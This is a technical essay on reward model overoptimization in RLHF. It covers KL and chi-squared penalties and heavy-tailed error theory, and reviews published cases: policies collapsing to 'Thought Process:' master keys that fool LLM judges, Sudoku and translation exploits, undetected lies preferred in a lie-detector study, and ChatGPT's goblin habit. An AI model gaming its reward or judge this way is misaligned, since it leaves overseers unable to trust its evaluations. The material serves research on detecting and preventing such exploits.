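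Suppose every response has an audit probability of at least q. A response with error e(y) contributes at least q · e(y) to the mean error, so no error can exceed E_D[e]/q, and the regret of the highest-scoring policy is at most 2E_D[e]/q. Regret therefore stays below L if the mean error is below qL/2. In the earlier toy example with three responses, the rarest has a probability of 2%, so a mean error below 0.001, which a person could check, guarantees a regret below 0.1. For responses of 2,048 tokens, q may be 10^−10,240 or less, and the guarantee then requires a mean error far too small for anyone to measure.

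A scorer can meet any positive limit ε on mean error and still be exploitable. Suppose it overrates one bad response by K, enough to rank that response first, and scores everything else correctly. If the data distribution gives the bad response a probability below ε/K, the scorer passes, but a policy trained to maximize the score always writes the bad response. Such distributions are realistic because a competent reference policy seldom writes bad responses, and a better one supplies even fewer of them to test the scorer on.

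Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes movement away from a reference policy. The formula for the best KL-penalized policy shows why. Suppose every ordinary answer has a quality of 1 and is correctly scored 1, while one response with a quality of 0 has a reference probability of one in a million and a score of 2.84. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, that response's lead of 1.84 points multiplies its odds by exp(18.4), or about 98 million, so the best penalized policy produces it 99% of the time. Average quality falls from 1 to 0.01, even though the reward model's mean error under the reference policy is 0.0000028.

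A rarer response would need a larger lead, but only by β times the logarithm of how much rarer it is. Its contribution to the mean error falls almost in proportion to its probability. So for any threshold on mean error, however strict, there is a reference policy under which a scorer of this kind passes.

### Which responses the data must cover

The regret bound requires accuracy on both the best responses and the chosen ones. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that a cautious learner needs accuracy only on the best responses. The result assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, as in the two-feature example, the comparisons determine only those combinations of weights that change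 a score gap in the data.

The counterexample has four possible responses with three features each. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the third feature is always zero.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | one with response 2 |
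| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | none |

Nearly all the data concern responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. Only one comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives evidence about the first feature's weight. Response 3 is better, but under the Bradley–Terry formula a noisy annotator prefers response 2 about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive instead of −1. The scorer then ranks response 1 or 2 highest, and a policy that follows this ranking loses at least one point of quality compared with response 4. After allowing for chance in the other labels, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 however large n is.

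An audit on pairs of the same kind would barely detect the error. With n = 10,000, only one held-out pair in 10,000 would test the first feature, and the scorer ranks responses 1 and 2 about as well as anyone could. The error comes from one unlucky label, which the other 9,999 training pairs do not correct.

Zhu and colleagues analyze pessimism as a remedy. The learner forms a set of weight vectors that are plausible given the data, and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. Responses 1 and 2 have low worst-case values because they depend on the first feature's weight, which is highly uncertain. Response 4 has a higher worst-case value, even though no annotator compared it with anything. It differs from response 3 only in the second feature, exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so thousands of comparisons are informative about it.

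Pessimism works because, if the true weights are in the plausible set, a policy's worst-case value never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case value, so its true value is at least the worst-case value of the best policy. It therefore falls short of the best policy by no more than the uncertainty about the best policy alone. If the data cover the features of the best responses, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor across problems of this type.

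All of this assumes that the features are right. Response 4 gets a good estimate only because quality is a weighted sum of known features. When Zhu and colleagues let the score be a nonlinear function of its parameters, their error bound gains a term that does not vanish with more data, and they leave open how to remove it. No one can compute the set of plausible weights exactly for a large network, so they suggest penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point as a practical substitute. This is one justification for the KL penalty in standard training.

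### What the KL penalty rules out

Some exploits incur a very large KL penalty. As before, a policy that always writes a string with reference probability p has a KL of ln(1/p) nats, and the table gives this value for four kinds of output. The repeated phrase is a made-up example in which each of the first ten tokens has a probability of one in 100,000 and each later token has a probability of 99%.

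| What the policy always writes | KL, nats | Penalty at β = 0.1 | Ratio 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare opener, p = 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.92 | 10^4 |
| A response with p = 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1.4 | 10^6 |
| A phrase repeated for 2,048 tokens | 136 | 13.6 | 10^59 |
| 2,048 unrelated tokens, 1 in 100,000 each | 23,600 | 2,360 | 10^10,240 |

A reward model would have to overrate the last output by more than two thousand points before the reward outweighed the KL penalty for writing it. Reward models do not usually produce such scores. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers. At β = 0.1, a 26-point lead offsets about 260 nats, enough for the repeated phrase but for only about 23 unrelated tokens with probability one in 100,000 each. A policy that writes many different nonsense strings incurs a smaller penalty than one that always writes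 the same string, because the penalty depends on the strings' combined probability. If any of 1,000 equally unlikely tokens would do at every position, the penalty per token falls from 11.5 nats to 4.6, but the total for the last output is still over 9,000.

A response that consists only of an opening sentence can incur little penalty for departing from the reference policy. If the reference policy begins half its answers with the same friendly sentence, and stops right after it in one of every 5,000 of those answers, the opener alone has a probability of one in 10,000. A reward lead of less than one point is then enough to offset the penalty. Training runs have collapsed into short openers of this sort.

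Many developers limit the total KL instead of fixing β, so it is useful to know what a given limit permits. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Earlier work, including Gao and colleagues', had treated this expression as the exact value. It is nearly exact when each individual response is very unlikely, as with long text, but can be far too high otherwise. For example, if there are only two equally likely responses, the KL cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for any n.

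Best-of-1,000 is harmless in the one-in-a-million example. It meets a flawed response in about 0.1% of its batches, so the mean error rises by 0.04. But another policy can spend the same 5.9 nats very differently. If a share α of its answers comes from a set with reference probability q, and the rest of its behaviour stays in proportion, its KL is

α · ln(α/q) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − q))

With q at one in a million, a KL of 5.9 nats allows α to reach about 48%. A policy with that α has a mean error of 19 points, nearly 500 times the error of best-of-1,000, with no more KL. Its error is larger because its largest probability ratio is about 480,000, while the ratio under best-of-1,000 is at most 1,000. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of 480,000 is only about twice that of 1,000.

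With the same 5.9 nats of KL, the string of 2,048 unrelated tokens can make up at most about one answer in 4,000. If the scorer overrates it by 40 points, that adds 0.01 to the mean error. A limit on KL thus protects against long improbable text unless the scorer's errors there are enormous, but it hardly protects against short or merely uncommon responses.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. The paper measures how well the data cover a policy with the coverage coefficient, which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. For a policy that always writes a response with reference probability p, this is 1/p. A learner that trusts its reward estimates needs an amount of data that grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies it might choose, while a pessimistic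 learner needs only enough for the policy it is meant to match. Zhu and colleagues had found that standard training has the larger data requirement in the linear setting. Since preference data can hold enough information to avoid overoptimization, Huang and colleagues regard it as partly a fault of the algorithms.

Their proposal replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus one. The reason it suits the purpose is a second version of the ratio bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's mean error is at most

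√(E_D[e²]) · √(coverage coefficient)

when the audit samples from the reference policy. In the one-in-a-million example the mean squared error under the reference policy is 1,600 × 0.000001, or 0.0016, with a square root of 0.04. A policy that always answers from the flawed set, in the reference policy's proportions, has a coefficient of a million, with a square root of 1,000. The product is 40, again exactly the true error. Training on the learned score minus this product would therefore maximize a floor under true quality, and the flawed set would gain nothing from its 40-point advantage.

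For best-of-n, the bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply a coefficient of at most n²/(2n − 1), which is about 500 for n = 1,000. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly proves that optimizing a flawed reward with a chi-squared penalty improves the unknown true reward. Its penalty compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, rather than only their choices within a situation. In several test environments built to invite reward hacking, this penalty tended to produce a higher true reward than a KL penalty, and its results were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

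These guarantees require the mean squared error under the reference policy itself, but a developer can only estimate it from a sample. If none of the 10,000 audited responses comes from the flawed set, the estimate omits the errors on that set. A chi-squared penalty discourages large probability ratios between the optimized policy and the reference policy, but a penalty based on that estimate would be too weak.

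### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation for improbable text assumed errors of modest size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens if a few responses have enormous errors. Draw a response from the reference policy and call its score X. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

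Their first theorem is that if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, which raises the average by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases.

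With a power law P(X > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, a threshold of 1,000 means that 1% of answers have scores above 1,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. Moving the threshold to a million cuts the KL divergence to about 0.0003 nats, while the average score still rises by at least 10. With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), the same method gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold, so moving the threshold out no longer helps. A second theorem shows that whenever scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

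A third theorem extends the result from numbers to language models. The construction multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its score, and a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the resulting distribution over complete responses. Let the learned score be U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is now the error alone. If V is light-tailed but the error makes U heavy-tailed, some policies have near-zero KL from the reference policy and an arbitrarily high learned score, but no more true quality than that policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They found the same division between light and heavy tails when they selected every response above a score threshold instead of penalizing KL, so the weakness is not specific to the KL penalty.

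These results prove that bad policies exist, but training need not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow, possibly along with quality. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target. They consider a policy that can vary its ordinary quality, how often it exploits the scorer and how extreme the exploits are. It can raise its score without raising KL by making the exploits more extreme and lowering its ordinary quality, and at high scores the lower quality barely affects the average.

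The favourable theorem needs more. If V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and the two are independent, true quality rises without limit as β goes to zero. Independence is a strong requirement. In their counterexample, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with mean zero for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and exactly zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and right on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors, so strong selection never pushes average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues state the limit as 0, though the calculation gives 1.)

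*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, Pythia's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search that swapped tokens to raise Starling's score found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses. The string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.019 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of about 13.4 nats.

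Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. High-error responses may trigger features in the scorer that also make a response worse, which would fit the earlier examples of padding and lists. They acknowledge that other reward models may have heavier tails than the two they tested.

Like any audit, the tail test can miss rare flaws. Finding nothing unusual in 16,000 samples rules out, at 95% confidence, only flaws more common than about one in 5,000, and a few rarer responses with huge scores would decide whether the tail is heavy. Strictly, every tail ends somewhere, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has a highest possible score. The important quantity is therefore how high scores go among strings the policy can produce without too large a KL penalty. The token-swapping search went further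 than sampling but covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues say that stronger searches could give a different result.

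## Training runs that ended in degenerate output

Kwa and colleagues proved that bad policies exist but noted that training may not find them. In the cases below, it did. Researchers trained a policy in the ordinary way, without attacking the scorer, and the score went up, but the policy ended up writing something nobody wanted.

### Early cases

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short video clips. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but as a test they also fitted reward predictors only to clips from the start, when the agent still played badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern endlessly. The early clips probably showed many lost points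 and few won ones, so the predictor would have learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, describes a procedure that can avoid this. The researchers could repeat the training loop, with summaries from the current policy included in each new batch of comparisons, so people also judged whatever the policy had started to write.

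"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports what happens when a policy is optimized harder and harder against one fixed reward model. One post to be summarized came from a 28-year-old who wanted to know whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. At a KL divergence of 9 nats from the reference policy, the summary was a sensible sentence. At 260 nats, it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing. The reward model scored such summaries highly, but human raters gave them low ratings.

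A KL of 260 is very large for such a short text. If the summary has about 50 tokens, the trained policy made each token nearly 200 times as likely, on geometric average, as the reference policy did. A penalty of ordinary strength would usually keep the KL well below that.

### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

In a more recent run, the model's output collapsed to much shorter text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with reference answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response. It received the question, the response and the reference answer, and replied YES if the response's final answer matched the reference, for a reward of 1, or NO if it didn't, for a reward of 0. This should be easier than judging quality without a reference answer, since the judge's prompt contains the correct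 answer.

During the run, response length fell to under 30 tokens and the KL from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Another 3% of replies were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were similar sentences that didn't lead to an answer. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

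The starting model occasionally writes a bare opener on its own, so the KL penalty for always writing one is small. At this run's starting penalty weight of 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.09 points for an opener that the starting model writes once in 10,000 tries. With a pass rate of 90%, the opener would then score higher than honest work for any policy that answers fewer than about 81% of the questions correctly. These figures are only a rough guide because the run also rescaled its rewards.

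### Ten near-empty responses on five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues call such strings "master keys" and tested ten of them on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Two were "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The others were the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The roughly 18,000 questions came from five benchmarks. Two cover general knowledge and reasoning, and three cover mathematics, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to harder school problems (MATH) and a demanding American competition (AIME). The false positive rate is the share of questions on which a judge output YES for a response that contained no answer.

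The table lists each judge's average rate next to its accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges grade ordinary answers. Other teams fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM for grading.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
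| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The large open models did worst, but the best commercial models did worse on some benchmarks than their averages suggest. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 5% of the strings on the two general benchmarks and on GSM8K, but 25.6% on MATH and 28.2% on AIME. Its highest rate, 57.7%, was for a blank space on MATH. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on AIME but 17.6% on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics sets. Acceptance rates also varied with the wording of the string. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time, the Chinese equivalent 88.2%, the Spanish 27.7% and the Japanese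 12.9%.

The judges had clear instructions. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

An ordinary audit would have missed most of this. Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human grades on 500 responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to questions from the same five benchmarks. Five of the paper's authors set the human grades by majority vote. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. LLaMA3-70B and Omni-Judge both scored 0.81, yet LLaMA3-70B accepted empty responses more than five times as often as Omni-Judge.

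These models grade one response at a time against a known answer. They are not reward models trained on preference pairs, so the undetermined constants discussed earlier do not contribute to the failure, and the experiment is not evidence that a pairwise reward model would give "Solution" a high score. A judge choosing between the bare opener and a full answer might well choose the answer. The rates describe the 2024 and 2025 versions of these models, not judges in general.

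### Judge size, the question and the reasoning

In the Qwen2.5 family, which runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but its kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result instead of the response. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME.

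Deleting the question lowered the judge's acceptance rate for empty responses only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, one of the two general benchmarks, so something else must also lead the judge to accept them. LLaMA3-8B also fits the explanation poorly, because it accepted 82% of the empty responses on AIME, although a model of that size can solve few of the problems. Deleting the question is still an easy fix for mathematics. It suits open-ended questions less well, because whether two answers are equivalent often depends on the question.

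Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues asked four of the models to think step by step, drew five verdicts for each response and took the majority. On the first of the general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K, its rate rose from 87.6% to 95.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The smaller LLaMA model improved on every benchmark, though only slightly on GSM8K.

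The ten strings are not a complete list either. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences and words for entries close in meaning to the three English phrases, and tried two such entries for each phrase on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." passed on half of the GSM8K questions and "mental process" on 16%, and a rule that blocked only the original ten strings would have missed both.

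### Retraining the judges

Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on such responses. They started with 160,000 answers from earlier work, labelled by Qwen2.5-72B. To create 20,000 more examples, they had GPT-4o mini solve questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. A typical sentence was "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode", and none of the ten test strings appeared among them. After fine-tuning on all 180,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B had average false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.8%. The highest rate for any string on any benchmark was 5.4%.

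Retraining did not make ordinary grading worse. On 2,500 ordinary responses, the retrained 32B judge and the original Qwen2.5-72B both had a kappa of 0.89 with GPT-4o. On empty responses, the retrained judge was wrong 0.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

The added examples probably account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the model it started from. It also used a different prompt, which told it to assume that an unclear or incomplete solution is wrong. The extra 20,000 examples removed most of what was left, including an 11% rate for "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning.

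These measurements cover only fixed strings and sampled answers. A policy trained against a retrained judge could learn other exploits, such as phrases that imitate the end of a solution rather than its start. Zhao and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it to later work.

### Flaws that reinforcement learning amplified

A few years earlier, Pang and colleagues, whose Sudoku classifier appeared above, had also trained a model that exploited its reward with short outputs. The model's task was to summarize a cluster of news articles so that the summary was faithful to every article. The reward was a classifier's estimate of faithfulness, and the classifier was right on 79% of held-out examples. Its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens, and so no examples marking very short summaries as unacceptable. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries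 were at most two tokens long. One could argue that the classifier was right to rate them as faithful, since a summary that makes no claims cannot contradict the articles.

The same group planted a small labelling error in a Sudoku experiment to see how much damage it could do. The classifier learned from 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 broke the rules. These mislabelled grids were one in 2,000 of the total and the only ones in the data that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but it accepted all of 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7.

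A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of its puzzles correctly. The generator trained against the classifier received an average reward above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and it never got more than 15% correct. An audit drawn from the same data could not have caught this. Only about one grid in 2,000 in that data ends in 7, so a random sample of 1,000 would often contain none, and any it did contain would be mislabelled in the same way the classifier was mistaken.

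Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward on validation prompts, as a developer without a gold reward might. That choice favours exploitation, so the Sudoku results may show more of it than a more cautious choice would produce.

Their translation experiments had no planted error. In one, professional translators marked the mistakes in Chinese-to-English translations, and a scorer was trained on those marks to rate each word. The translators had judged 98.3% of ellipses ("...") to be free of error, since an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. The translation model learned to exploit this, and by the end of training more than three quarters of its translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the model overused "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the data but was almost always marked as correct. It wrote that countries "have been able to conduct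 the evidence" about a virus. In a third run, the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear throughout the translations.

These runs used a KL weight of 0.1, a hundred times the value in an Anthropic paper that Pang and colleagues cite for comparison. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the model before reinforcement learning. The favoured word differed between runs, which suggests underspecification. Retraining the scorer moved the flaw to another word, and Pang and colleagues expect that banning one word would only push the policy towards the next.

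The damage was harder to notice with BLEURT, whose training data contained almost no repetitive text. Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEURT score on test sentences from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of source texts longer than 180 tokens became increasingly repetitive as the score rose, and a stronger KL penalty did not fix this. Very few texts are that long, so a developer who checked a few random outputs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

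### Well-formed wrong sums

Exploits do not always look strange. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an inexpensive test of reinforcement learning methods based on a children's number game, in which the player combines N given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target K. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target 24, one solution is 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24. A program can check every answer, so the true reward is known. Before reinforcement learning, the policy, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types.

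The reward model was trained on ten responses to each training puzzle, all written by the same starting policy, and it did well on similar data. Using it to pick the best of five responses raised accuracy to 60%, compared with 61.9% using the checking program, so it captured about nine tenths of the available gain. It did much worse on two types of puzzle missing from training, where picking the best of 20 responses raised accuracy from 8.8% to 12.7% with the reward model and to 26.9% with the checking program.

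Next the team trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without the usual KL penalty. They had found the penalty either so strong that the model stopped learning or so weak that performance fell anyway. Accuracy kept improving when the checker supplied the reward, but it soon fell to zero with the reward model and no constraint. In place of the penalty, the team gave a score of −40 to any response containing a token outside the smallest set that holds 95% of the reference policy's probability. In the main run, which seems to have used this rule, accuracy rose for 2,500 steps and then sank below its starting level.

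If so, the policy found its exploits among responses in which every token was likely under the reference policy. The printed samples come from the run without any restraint and also look ordinary. For the target 24 and the numbers 3, 7, 4 and 2, the policy wrote 3×7=21, 4−2=2, 21+2=23, and the reward model gave it 4.2. Two solutions that the checker marked correct scored 6.0 and 8.9, but they answered other puzzles, and scores for different prompts are not comparable. One of them contains the step 7−7=1, so either the checker missed an error or 7/7 was misprinted.

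### Rewards for single steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution, unlike outcome reward models, which score the whole response. More frequent scores give the policy more guidance but also more opportunities to collect undeserved reward. If training adds up the scores, every harmless extra step increases the total, and if it averages them, leaving out any doubtful step raises the average. The translation scorer that Pang and colleagues trained is an extreme case because it scores every token, and the ellipses it rewarded are roughly what one would expect from this reasoning.

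The best-known report of problems with reward models at large scale comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025 it wrote that it had trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero without outcome or process reward models because it had found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. The report carries weight because DeepSeek was training a leading model and had a reason to want reward models to work. But it does not describe the outputs, so it is weak evidence that the policies wrote degenerate text rather than, say, plausible wrong proofs.

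### A study that looked for artifacts and found few

These reports all begin with a failure, but in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) checked for artifacts across a whole series of runs, most of which had nothing obviously wrong with them. They were studying dishonesty. A simple classifier used a model's internal activations to flag responses that were probably lies. A simulated careful labeller judged the flagged responses, and a simulated careless labeller judged the rest, usually preferring lies the classifier had missed. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting preference pairs, then trained a policy against it. The study covered Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion.

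To look for reward hacking, the team had GPT-4o score batches of each policy's responses from 0 to 1 for token-level artifacts, such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense, and for stylistic sameness, such as identical openings or closings. The Llama models rarely produced token-level artifacts, and GPT-4o mostly noticed stock phrases, such as "Certainly" at the start and an offer of more information at the end. The average of the two scores was mostly below 0.35 and was lower for larger Llama models.

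The smallest Qwen model was the clearest exception. Nearly all its responses opened with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you", then changed direction with "However". Many of them were truthful. The policy had apparently learned that this form scored highly whatever the content. A few responses also ended with the stray sentence "The rest proceeds as usual."

Reinforcement learning against a learned reward does not always end in gibberish, even when the reward model has learned to prefer undetected lies. But several choices in this study made gibberish less likely. A controller adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL near 0.15 nats, a target the team chose partly to avoid reward hacking. If that figure covers a whole response, a bare opener with a reference probability of one in 10,000 could make up at most about 3% of the answers. If it is a per-token average,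 the limit would be much looser. The reward model's loss also treated every label as having a 5% chance of being wrong, which limits the score gaps on easy pairs just as real disagreement among annotators does. The evaluation used 200 held-out prompts, too few to show an exploit that appears only on unusual inputs, as the repetition under BLEURT did.

### How often training collapses

These reports don't establish how often training ends in degenerate output. Zhao and colleagues compare one run that collapsed with one that did not, which is not enough to estimate a rate. Pang and colleagues say they aimed to show that reward gaming exists in text generation, and they leave open how easily it arises in practice. They introduced the flaw deliberately in their Sudoku experiments and left out the usual KL penalty in the puzzle run.

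Publication bias works in both directions. Researchers are more likely to write up a policy that answers every question with "Thought Process:" than a run that merely levelled off, because the failure is more striking. But a developer who sees response length crash in the training logs will probably stop the run, change a setting and publish nothing. Published cases are also limited to failures that somebody noticed. A collapse to under 30 tokens shows up in any plot of response length, while detecting well-formed wrong sums or repetition in a few long translations requires a trusted check of quality.

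The lie-detector study comes closest to a systematic count because it scored every combination of model size and detector setting, 25 of them for Llama. If none of those runs collapsed, and they were independent runs of the same kind, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, and that bound would hold only for a KL limit as tight as the study's. To estimate the rate in ordinary practice, a developer would have to repeat a normal training setup many times with different random seeds, check the outputs of every run against a trusted measure of quality, and publish both the successful and failed runs.

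## Unforeseen rewarded habits in deployed models

Companies rarely publish the training runs behind their products, but OpenAI has described two cases in which training rewards gave ChatGPT an unintended habit. In both cases the text was fluent, and no training curve showed the problem, unlike with "Thought Process:", where response length crashed.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first saw this clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked that the check include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin"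 by 52%.

OpenAI was not very worried by the numbers at the time. The post gives no base rate, but a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. For example, if one response in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards. An audit of 1,000 responses would probably have found none before or after the launch.

The creatures became much more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the model's prompt. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension through language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it. OpenAI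 reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt explained some of the whimsy but not why it grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. It used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

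OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would happen about 1.3% of the time, and chance would be an even weaker explanation with more datasets. So the preference is probably real, but it may not be for the words themselves. An output with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblin with something duller and leaving the rest alone, the kind of edit Bharadwaj and colleagues used, would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

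A small reward preference would have been enough to produce the 175% rise. Under the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, a lead of 0.1 points at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7, close to that rise. A lead of 0.46 points would take a word from one response in 10,000 to about one in 100. That larger change would add only about 0.04 nats of KL, well within even the tight target of 0.15 nats in the lie-detector study. OpenAI has not published its penalty or its reward scale, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the policy can be.

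### What kind of reward it was

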